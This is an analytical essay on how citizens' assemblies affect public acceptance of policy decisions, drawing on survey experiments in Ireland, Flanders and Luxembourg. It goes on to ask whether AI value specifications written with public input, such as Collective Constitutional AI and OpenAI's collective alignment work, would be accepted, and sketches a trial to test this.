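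Under Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a statement that is sent to voters. A voter who changes her mind after reading it may trust the panel, or she may find one of the arguments convincing. Comparing people who read the statement with people who didn't can't separate these explanations. It also can't show that the statement had any effect, because people who read official material before voting probably differ from those who don't.

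The minister could separate the effect of the verdict from that of the arguments by randomly dividing a survey sample into four groups. The first would hear nothing about the assembly, the second would hear only its verdict, the third would hear only its arguments, without learning where they came from, and the fourth would hear both. Suppose support for the hiring rule is 45% in the group that heard nothing, 47% with the verdict, 56% with the arguments and 57% with both. The arguments would then account for nearly all the change, and she would do better to publicise them than the 70 to 30 vote.

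### Accepting a decision one opposed

People tend to accept a decision, and to think the process was fair, when they get what they wanted. Researchers call the match between a decision and a person's preferences outcome favourability. Germann and colleagues held it constant by telling all respondents that the final decision had gone against them. Half read that parliament had made the decision, and half that voters had made it in a referendum. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

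| What respondents read about the assembly | Parliament decided: fairness | Parliament decided: acceptance | Referendum decided: fairness | Referendum decided: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was no assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| It disagreed with the respondent, and the final decision followed it | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| It agreed with the respondent, but the final decision overruled it | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

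(The averages are calculated from the published regression results.)

When parliament followed an assembly's advice, people who disagreed with both were 0.8 points more willing to accept the decision than people who read about parliament alone. Since the assembly hadn't changed their opinions of basic income, it seems to have made them more willing to accept a decision they still disagreed with. When parliament overruled an assembly that had taken the respondent's side, acceptance was almost the same as with no assembly. A referendum raised acceptance by 1.3 points even without an assembly, perhaps because it gives a say to everyone rather than to the few people in an assembly.

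The 0.8-point effect doesn't directly show how many more people would accept a decision. If answers followed a bell curve with the spread found in the study, the share of losers above the midpoint of the scale would rise from about 58% to 70%. If the same happened among the 55% who don't support the hiring rule, and everyone who supports it would accept it anyway, overall acceptance would rise from about 77% to 83%. These figures illustrate how a noticeable effect among losers can become a modest one in the whole population, but they aren't a forecast for the minister, because they rely on Irish answers about basic income.

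The Irish figures may also be too high for Ireland itself. In the sample, 71% favoured the basic income, compared with 55% in a representative survey, so most respondents had just read that they wouldn't get a policy they supported. A later experiment on the same proposal found that supporters responded more favourably than opponents to an assembly's involvement.

The gains came from people with little trust in politicians. Among those who trusted politicians more, an assembly made no difference, even when parliament followed its advice. This is evidence against an implication of Ballangé's argument, that the most distrustful citizens would be the hardest for an assembly to convince. However, Germann and colleagues caution that results for subgroups are less reliable than results for the whole sample.

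### When the government doesn't follow the advice

Overruling an assembly mostly cancelled the benefit of having one in Ireland, but it did harm in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, asked 3,102 people to read invented newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra 10 million euros on transport. In some versions, 50 citizens chosen by lot recommended two of eight possible measures, and the government then adopted both, one or neither. In other versions, the government decided without asking citizens.

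Full adoption of the assembly's recommendations raised people's willingness to accept the outcome by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a decision by the government alone. Adopting neither recommendation lowered it by 0.53 points. Ratings of fairness rose by 0.64 points with full adoption and fell by the same amount with none. Trust in the government on transport changed less, rising by 0.20 points with full adoption and falling by 0.26 with none.

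Chance is unlikely to explain why the Irish experiment found no such harm. On a 0–10 scale, the Flemish fall in acceptance would be about 0.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for how the Irish parliament's overruling of the assembly affected acceptance ran from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.5, so a fall of 0.9 is well outside it. Irish people may be more used to seeing politicians reject some of an assembly's proposals. The Irish respondents whose assembly was overruled had also just read that it agreed with them, which may have consoled them, whereas the Flemish assembly's measures were picked at random.

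When the Flemish government adopted one recommendation and replaced the other, every measure of support was 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than when it had consulted no citizens. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory, but it should worry sponsors of mini-publics on AI, since many of these bodies make a dozen or more recommendations. Van Dijk and Lefevere also cite OECD figures for 55 mini-publics, of which about four in ten had all their recommendations implemented, five in ten had some implemented and one in ten had none. Germann and colleagues cite figures showing that the French government rejected 53% of the proposals from the Citizens' Convention for Climate and modified or watered down another 37%.

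If the minister adopts the hiring rule, the assembly's support may make opponents a little more willing to accept it. If she rejects the rule, its supporters will know that 70 people who studied the question agreed with them. Neither experiment tested whether explaining the rejection publicly would soften their reaction. She could test this by telling a random half of respondents only that she had rejected the rule, and telling the other half her reasons as well.

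### Getting one's way and being treated fairly

Germann and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the surest way to make decisions acceptable is to give more people the outcome they want. Measuring how much more the outcome matters than a fair process requires an experiment that varies both, as the Flemish one did. Before reading the article, respondents ranked the eight transport measures from best to worst. The experiment randomly varied which two the government adopted in the article, so a respondent could get anything from her two favourites to the two she liked least. Van Dijk and Lefevere scored these results on a 13-point scale of outcome favourability.

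The researchers expected the effects of the mini-public to hold whatever people thought of the adopted measures, and the effects on perceived fairness did. People rated the process as fairer when the government took all of the citizens' advice, and less fair when it took none, whether or not they liked the result. The effects on acceptance were less consistent. Full adoption had no statistically significant effect on acceptance among people who strongly disliked the measures, whose acceptance a government most needs. Ignoring the advice had no statistically significant effect on acceptance among people who were very pleased with what the government did instead.

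But few people were at either extreme. Eight measures form 28 pairs, so only about one respondent in 28 would have got their two least favourite measures. About 620 people read each version of the article, so about 22 per version would have been in this group, too few for a precise estimate.

Van Dijk and Lefevere's main results show how the effect of process changed with the outcome, but not how much getting a preferred outcome mattered by itself. The minister could measure both for the hiring rule. She would tell a random half of a sample that the government had adopted the rule and the other half that it had rejected it, and mention the assembly to only some of the people in each half. If 90% accept a decision they wanted and 50% accept one they didn't, getting the preferred outcome raises acceptance by 40 percentage points. If mentioning the assembly raises acceptance of an unwanted decision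 from 50% to 58%, its involvement adds eight points.

Those two figures would also help her decide where to focus her effort. With an outcome effect that large, amending the rule so that some opponents come to like it might win more acceptance than advertising the assembly to people who still oppose the rule. But the amended rule would differ somewhat from the one the assembly recommended, and the public may see the change as partial adoption.

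### Telling people who the members were

Assemblies appeal to people partly because their members seem ordinary. In Northern Ireland, Pow, van Dijk and Marien found that people tended to think members of mini-publics were more like them than elected politicians were. Van Dijk and Lefevere report that people who see members as like themselves are more supportive of mini-publics and more willing to accept their conclusions. If so, people should be less willing to accept an assembly's conclusions when they learn that its members were not much like the public.

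Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, tested this with 1,308 people in Ireland, again using the basic income proposal. Parliament always decided against the respondent, and so did the assembly if there was one. Some respondents read that the assembly closely matched the adult population. Others were given exact figures showing that graduates, or people who had initially disagreed with the respondent, were overrepresented by either 5 or 20 percentage points.

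An assembly that matched the population raised both fairness and acceptance by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with a decision by parliament alone. The table shows how much of that gain remained when the assembly's membership was skewed.

| Skew in the membership | Fairness gain remaining | Acceptance gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points too many graduates | 53% | 29% |
| 20 points too many graduates | 41% | 29% |
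| 5 points too many people from the other side | 47% | 47% |
| 20 points too many people from the other side | None | None |

(The percentages are calculated from rounded effects, so small differences between them mean little.)

A skew of 5 points is hard to avoid. Even an assembly of 100 drawn perfectly at random from an evenly divided public would be off by at least 5 points more than a third of the time. Organisers who publish an honest comparison with the population may therefore lose about half of the possible gain in acceptance by chance alone. The 20-point result is a stronger warning for an assembly on AI. If 68 of the minister's 100 members had supported the hiring rule on the first morning, opponents could have said that its supporters were over-represented by 23 points.

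Figures from a real assembly had much less effect. In 2022 Luxembourg's government convened a climate assembly, the Klima-Biergerrot. Researchers surveyed 2,250 people and gave randomly assigned groups true information about the assembly's members. One group learned that 80% of members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population. Other groups learned that members were more educated, more interested in politics or more concerned about the environment than the public. Another group learned that the share of Luxembourg nationals matched the population exactly. None of the six facts significantly changed people's average willingness to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one.

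The researchers also used respondents' earlier opinions to separate people who had been willing to accept such an assembly's proposals from those who hadn't. Among the willing, three of the five facts about unfair representation lowered acceptance. Among the rest, being told that nationals were fairly represented raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4 out of 10. All four effects were in the direction the researchers had predicted, but they came from 12 comparisons, and none would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

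The Irish respondents had more reason to object. They had just lost, and in the versions about attitudes, the extra members came from the side that had beaten them. The Luxembourg assembly hadn't yet made any recommendations, so nobody could blame a skewed membership for a recommendation they disliked. If that explains the difference, people would react little to an assembly's membership when it opens and more once it recommends something they dislike. An early survey could therefore falsely reassure a minister.

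People don't seem to want an assembly that over-represents their own group. Irish graduates were no more forgiving than other respondents when graduates were over-represented. In Luxembourg, highly educated people became almost a point less accepting when they learned that people with less education were under-represented. Even graduates may therefore be less accepting of an assembly on AI that has too many graduates.

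### When AI runs the discussion

Some organisers now use software to moderate discussions or summarise arguments, which could affect how people see the result. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested how 1,850 people in Germany reacted to the use of AI in deliberation in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from 12 that included recruiting a balanced group, summarising content and checking facts. AI would do the task in three of the descriptions, and people would do it in the other three. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality they expected from the deliberation.

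Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the work, about 15% of a standard deviation. Expected quality was 0.29 points lower, about 22% of a standard deviation. Respondents disliked the use of AI to summarise content and to structure or combine arguments, which researchers often consider its most promising uses. They were about as happy for AI to check facts as for people to do it, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think AI is less suited to that.

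The penalty depended heavily on people's views of AI. For an otherwise typical person, the results imply that interest would fall by 0.56 points if their perception of AI's risks was two points above average, but by only 0.04 if it was two points below. A mini-public on AI policy that advertises AI-run discussions may therefore put off the people most worried about AI, which would add to volunteer bias on the attitude the organisers need to represent.

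Some of this reluctance may fade with experience. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point to other research in which people who had tried AI-assisted deliberation were more satisfied with it than with human facilitation. But people have to decide whether to accept an invitation before they have tried it. The German experiment also didn't measure whether respondents would accept a recommendation from a discussion run by AI. Acceptance seems likely to be a problem because respondents expected such discussions to be of lower quality, but this would need to be tested.

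### From a survey to a campaign

The experiments on acceptance covered basic income, transport and climate policy, but not AI. Most used hypothetical scenarios, and people give up nothing by saying they would accept an invented decision. An employer who told a survey that he accepted a rule requiring a person to read every job application might feel differently once he had to pay someone to do it.

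The respondents also read a description of the assembly immediately before answering, which few citizens would do. The Irish researchers had already removed people who failed an attention check. Even so, only about 40% of respondents in the first Irish experiment could recall the whole decision process and its outcome. Many people will never hear of an assembly, as happened before Ontario's referendum. If only half the public hears of the minister's assembly, and it has no effect on the other half, the average gain will be half as large.

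Each respondent read one account once and answered straight away, so these experiments don't show whether a gain in acceptance would last until a law took effect, or what would happen if a government held one assembly after another and ignored them all. Germann and colleagues think repeated refusals might cause a backlash even in Ireland, where a single refusal did not.

A real verdict would also meet opposition. The Irish respondents read that the media had widely debated the pros and cons of basic income, but nobody tried to persuade them that the assembly was biased or badly run. The closest thing to such an attack was Germann's sentence about members' views, which eliminated the whole gain when it described a 20-point skew. In a campaign, the hiring rule's opponents could repeat a sentence like that for months. The minister could prepare by showing a random half of her survey sample the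 opponents' best criticism of the assembly, along with the organisers' reply, before asking whether they would accept the rule.

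## Judging whether the public would accept values for AI written by an assembly

If the minister's hiring rule becomes law, employers will have to follow something close to the text the assembly approved. An assembly that writes values for a chatbot has less control over the result, because engineers then have to train a model on its value specification, a written set of principles meant to govern how an AI system behaves. Most users will never read the specification and will judge the chatbot by its answers, so the public could like the principles and dislike the chatbot, or the reverse.

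In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used public input to train an AI model in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on statements on the online platform Polis. It wasn't a mini-public, because there was no learning phase or group discussion, although Anthropic calls the process deliberation. An assembly's principles would still have to go through much the same steps after the vote, and public agreement can be lost at each step.

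### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In a pilot without this filter, many people had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But people can hear of ChatGPT without discussing it, so the filter probably excluded more of the public than that figure suggests, including many people who will use chatbots.

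The organisers started the vote with 21 example statements to show participants what a useful one looked like. Seven were based on Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot, Claude. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation by the Collective Intelligence Project. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training on a constitution couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. People who cared most about reporting illegal activity would therefore find nothing about it in the final document.

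None of the participants voted on all 275 statements. They cast 38,252 votes in total, so the average participant voted on at most about one in seven of the statements.

To choose among the statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted participants by their voting patterns into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score for a statement is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the estimated share of the second. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree. Overall support is about 83%, but the score is only

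0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57

and the lowest score in the final constitution was 0.723. A statement could reach that score with 85% agreement in both groups, or with unanimous support in one group and 72.3% in the other.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because a statement needed more than a bare majority and either group could block it. But the measure protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough on many statements to form their own group. If 5% of each group rejected a statement on religious grounds and everyone else agreed, the score would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the statement would easily pass.

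The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, because they thought a document of similar length would be safer for training. This produced the cut-off of 0.723, which wasn't based on any view about how much agreement a rule needs. The scores were also imprecise. On average, a statement received at most 139 votes, about 50 of them from the smaller group, so chance could have decided which statements fell just above or below the cut-off.

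Selecting for consensus also left out some of the hardest questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to be included in the constitution. Users will still ask chatbots questions that involve this conflict, such as whether vaccination should be compulsory. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

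The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A person might agree with the first version and still prefer a frank answer to the most respectful one. Huang and colleagues don't report a vote on the reworded principles.

The public constitution shared roughly half of its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The 50% overlap doesn't mean the public rejected half of Anthropic's principles, because participants never voted on most of them, and an idea could be missing because nobody thought to submit it.

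### From the constitution to the chatbot

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares two possible answers to each prompt in a database and picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. Anthropic then uses these choices to train the chatbot to prefer such answers. A principle will have little effect if no prompt raises its subject. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, says that using the same prompts for both constitutions was probably a mistake, because the prompts may not have been relevant to some of the public's principles.

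The engineers also had to balance harmlessness against helpfulness. Early versions of the chatbot answered "hey" by apologizing for their previous harmful responses. The team solved this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data. That adjustment changed the chatbot a great deal, and no participant had voted on it.

*C3AI* (2025) cites research by Kundu and colleagues, who found that training a model on a few general principles made it relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. Earlier comparisons on AI and electoral reform suggest that people agree more readily on the general direction than on the details, so the assembly's most widely supported principles may do the least to determine how the chatbot answers a difficult question.

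The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. In the table, "Public" is the model trained on the public's principles, and "Standard" is the one trained on Anthropic's.

| Test | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |
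| Similarity to Americans' answers in opinion surveys | 2 to 3 points lower across the political spectrum | 2 to 3 points higher |
| Helpfulness score from human raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness score from human raters | 0 | 22 |

(Huang and colleagues treat a higher score on the last row as better in their text, although they label it "harmfulness" in their table.)

The model trained on the public's principles gave answers less like the American public's. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, as its principles on impartiality would suggest. If so, the constitution had its intended effect. People with opinions of their own can still want a chatbot to be impartial, so how closely its answers match their opinions is a poor measure of whether they would accept it.

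The human raters chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means they would choose the Standard model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the gap barely statistically significant, but Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

The raters' judgments are the closest thing to a public verdict on the finished model, but the raters were paid workers from a data-labelling platform. They compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and didn't say whether they would accept a chatbot with these values. Huang and colleagues don't report showing the constitution to a new sample of the public. They also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed it, and *C3AI* notes that researchers had not yet investigated this for individual principles. If people disliked the model, it would be hard to tell whether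 they were rejecting the public's principles or the way training had applied them.

### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, about a chatbot's answers instead of its principles. It compared their views with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, which participants didn't read. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

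The 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of people accept the Model Spec. If it counts how often a person and the model ranked two answers in the same order, random guessing would score 50%. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Its rankings might often have matched people's even if the document had said something else.

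Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest, either on principle or because they weren't feasible. It also said it was less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy.

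OpenAI had a model check whether participants' written reasons supported the changes its researchers had proposed, but it didn't ask the participants about the final wording. OpenAI acknowledges that only people themselves could say whether they supported a change and its effects on the model's behaviour. Participants also judged each prompt in isolation, so in OpenAI's example, someone might favour allowing erotica without having considered children's safety.

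There have been larger consultations since 2023. In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. She doesn't describe any vote on principles. She also says that a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026.

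None of these exercises tested public acceptance directly. To do that, a company would have to show the specification, or the answers of a model trained on it, to people who did not help write it, and ask whether they would accept it.

### Agreeing on principles and disagreeing about answers

Many people would probably accept a specification written by an assembly. The Americans in the 2023 experiment agreed with one another about most things. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. The public's constitution also didn't make the model noticeably less capable, so users wouldn't have to give up quality.

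A fair process could help with any remaining disagreement. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that designers should look for principles that people widely consider fair instead of trying to program the true moral theory into machines. On this view, people who disagree with some of the principles may still be content with the result because they had an equal say in it. The Irish experiments on basic income support a modest version of this claim, but most of a chatbot's users will have had no say, so they would have to be content that other people had one.

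The main reason for doubt is that people can agree on a principle while thinking of different cases. Under the public constitution, the model should present balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation and avoid endorsing misinformation. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why the scientific consensus is that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. Most people would probably prefer the explanation. But people who support both balance and accuracy may disagree about whether a story about vaccines or diets has another side. OpenAI's results fit this pattern, with high agreement on objectivity and less on pseudoscience, but they are only weak evidence for it because the participants never said whether they supported objectivity as a principle.

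The two groups that disagreed about liberty and the common good might well agree on specific cases, preferring the same answer to most of the questions that users actually ask. An assembly might therefore produce a more acceptable chatbot if it approved answers to a few dozen difficult questions as well as writing principles. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could also review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It could review a chatbot similarly, by reading a random sample of its past answers.

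Raters found the two models about equally helpful and almost equally harmless, even though their constitutions shared only about half of their concepts. So who writes the values might make little difference to how people feel about a chatbot they use every day. But these ratings are a crude test of values, because a user could find two answers equally helpful and still object strongly to the moral advice in one of them.

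Who sponsors an assembly could affect public acceptance more than how it is run. Rose mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI guardrails. A company that convenes an assembly, edits its text and adopts only part of it may get little credit, and the Flemish transport experiment suggests that partial adoption can be worse than not consulting the public. The company also chooses the questions. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises OpenAI's earlier call for democratic input to AI as "too anodyne", because the discussions would centre on questions that AI companies found a nuisance. People who don't want chatbots in schools at all may not value a chance to decide how chatbots should talk about politics.

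National differences are another obstacle. OpenAI's participants all had to read English, which excluded most people in some of their countries. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with respondents to the World Values Survey in 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. An American assembly could make a chatbot more acceptable to Americans without making it more acceptable in Nigeria or Indonesia.

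### A council that chooses constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. Its 100 randomly selected members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions but not write any. Candidate constitutions could come from AI companies, a handful of research organisations, or members of the public who collected at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test how models trained on each candidate behaved. Only companies that wanted federal contracts would have to use one of the three chosen constitutions.

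The tests are an advantage over the 2023 experiment because members could consider a model's behaviour before choosing its constitution. Offering three constitutions also leaves more room for disagreement. If Americans are split over how much a chatbot should say about politics, the council could choose one constitution that favours restraint and one that favours frankness. But each federal agency would presumably pick one model, and citizens who dealt with that agency would have to use it whether or not they liked its constitution.

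The council would be a poor predictor of public acceptance for other reasons too. After three months of briefings and up to two years in office, its members would know far more about AI than the public. Lafont's complaint that deliberators stop resembling the public would apply more strongly to them than to people who met for four weekends. Experts in government and industry would write the briefings, and some of the candidates would come from companies hoping to sell models to the government. Members of Climate Assembly UK couldn't choose a future without a tax on flying, and council members could likewise have to choose among constitutions that all share something the public dislikes. The 100,000 signatures offer some protection against this, but they would only show that a small, motivated group wanted an alternative.

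Frazier says his proposal raises many questions and may have fatal flaws. It would be easier to judge if the government showed the three winning constitutions, and answers from models trained on them, to a fresh sample of the public before the constitutions took effect. If most of the sample found all three unacceptable, the council could choose again.

### A constitution for the world

Landemore's essay proposes a more ambitious plan, with three stages that could each stand alone if time ran out. She hopes it would lead to a global constitution for AI that most people in the world would find acceptable.

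1. AI models would consult hundreds of millions of users through existing chatbots and produce a first draft within months. The results could show where regions disagreed, for instance if Western respondents put more weight on privacy and Africans and Indians on development.
2. People would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies would consider the main issues, ideally alongside referendums. A global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

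The constitution wouldn't be legally binding. Landemore expects it to gain influence the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, as governments and campaigners began to cite the declaration and countries that ignored it damaged their reputations.

She admits that a draft based on chatbot users, who may not be representative, would have limited legitimacy. She defends it by arguing that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this instead of starting again. That may be a good argument for beginning with an imperfect text, but it's a weak reason to expect people to accept the text now, because those left out of early constitutions often spent decades fighting to change them.

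AI models would also write the first draft, and The Economist's investigation gives Landemore reason to worry that they would bias it towards their own values. She suggests having several models debate the text to create a record of where they disagree. That might expose some of the bias, but models that share a bias may not disagree about it. The referendums in the third stage would be a better check, since people who hadn't taken part would vote on the result. But the referendums depend on governments more than any other part of the plan does, and some governments don't hold free votes.

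In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed a global assembly on the pace of AI development, not the values of chatbots. They compare the race between companies and countries to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare of his own, but will chase a hare if he expects somebody else to leave. They argue that companies and governments would likewise agree to slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. For that they need a way to check on each other and a witness they all find credible, since evaluators hired by AI companies can't reassure a rival government.

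This kind of assembly would need the trust of the US and Chinese governments more urgently than that of ordinary users. Public acceptance would still matter if either government wanted to ignore the assembly, because it could more easily reject a verdict that its own citizens saw as foreign interference. Who organised the assembly could therefore matter as much as who sat in it. In an earlier proposal published in Fortune (2023), Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota wanted the United Nations to commission the process and AI leaders to help design it. The AI leaders' role would be hard to reconcile with the independence that the 2026 proposal calls for.

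*AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly to relying on random selection and deliberation. People enter politics as members of groups with interests to defend, and they accept a defeat partly because they expect to keep bargaining and perhaps win later. A temporary assembly of strangers can't offer them that chance. The essay's example is an American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, described in David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*. Doctors, scientists, patients and donor families argued for a decade about how much weight to give factors such as age and medical history. Not everyone was happy with the outcome, but most of those involved could accept it.

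The kidney case seriously challenges the 2026 proposals, because people accepted an algorithm's values after the affected groups had negotiated over it, without any lottery. Such a negotiation would be hard to repeat for a general-purpose chatbot, because its users include almost everyone rather than a group with a shared problem, like kidney patients, and the company would replace the model many times during ten years of talks. For a narrower system, such as software that screens job applicants, the minister could bring together employers, unions and rejected applicants and let an assembly comment on what they agreed.

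### A trial with three authors

A randomised trial could show whether knowing that an assembly helped write a value specification makes people more willing to accept it. Everyone in a representative sample would read the same two-page text. A third would learn that a citizens' assembly had helped write it, a third that experts had, and a third that an AI company had. The researchers could avoid lying by having all three work on the text and telling each group of respondents about only one contributor.

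Respondents would then read answers from a model trained on the specification. Some of the questions it answers should be about politics, sex and pseudoscience, where OpenAI found the most disagreement. Respondents could rate how acceptable it would be for a chatbot they used to behave as the text describes, and as the answers show, on the scale from the University of Maryland's survey, where 5 out of 10 means "just tolerable". A random half should see the answers before the text, because people who have just approved a principle may be reluctant to reject an answer that follows from it.

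The sample has to be large, because the author's name may have only a small effect. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between 50% acceptance with one author and 55% with another. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it exists (80% power), and they test at the 5% level. The number of people they need in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

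where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.55 and 0.50, this gives

7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

or about 4,700 people in all three groups. Three groups allow three comparisons, which increases the risk of a false positive. A strict correction for this raises the number to about 2,080 per group. To detect a difference of 2.5 points instead of 5, the researchers would need about four times as many people.

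Suppose 70% of people find the text acceptable when it is credited to an assembly and 60% when it is credited to a company, but 57% of each group find the model's answers acceptable. Crediting the assembly would then have increased acceptance of the text but not of the answers. A company could still use the result in its advertising, but it shouldn't expect fewer complaints from users.

So far the trial tests only the effect of the assembly's name. To find out whether an assembly chooses better principles, the researchers could add the company's own specification and show each document, with answers from the model based on it, to a random half of every group. They could compare the two documents without recruiting more people, but they would need roughly four times the sample to detect a 5-point difference in how much the assembly's name helped each one.

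The assembly's members should also rate the text and the chatbot's answers, on the same scale and without discussing their ratings. Suppose 90% of members find the text acceptable and 88% the answers, compared with 70% and 55% of people who read the assembly's text under its own name. The members' ratings would correctly predict that a majority accepts both, but they would overestimate support for the text by 20 percentage points and for the answers by 33.

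An average of 55% could hide a minority that strongly objects. A group that makes up a tenth of the population would have about 156 people in each arm of the trial, and two samples of that size can differ by 11 points by chance. The researchers would have to recruit extra people from any minority whose objections they expected to matter, such as religious believers who might dislike the model's answers on sex. They would also need a full sample in each country where the company planned to use the specification, which would mean almost 33,000 people across the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.
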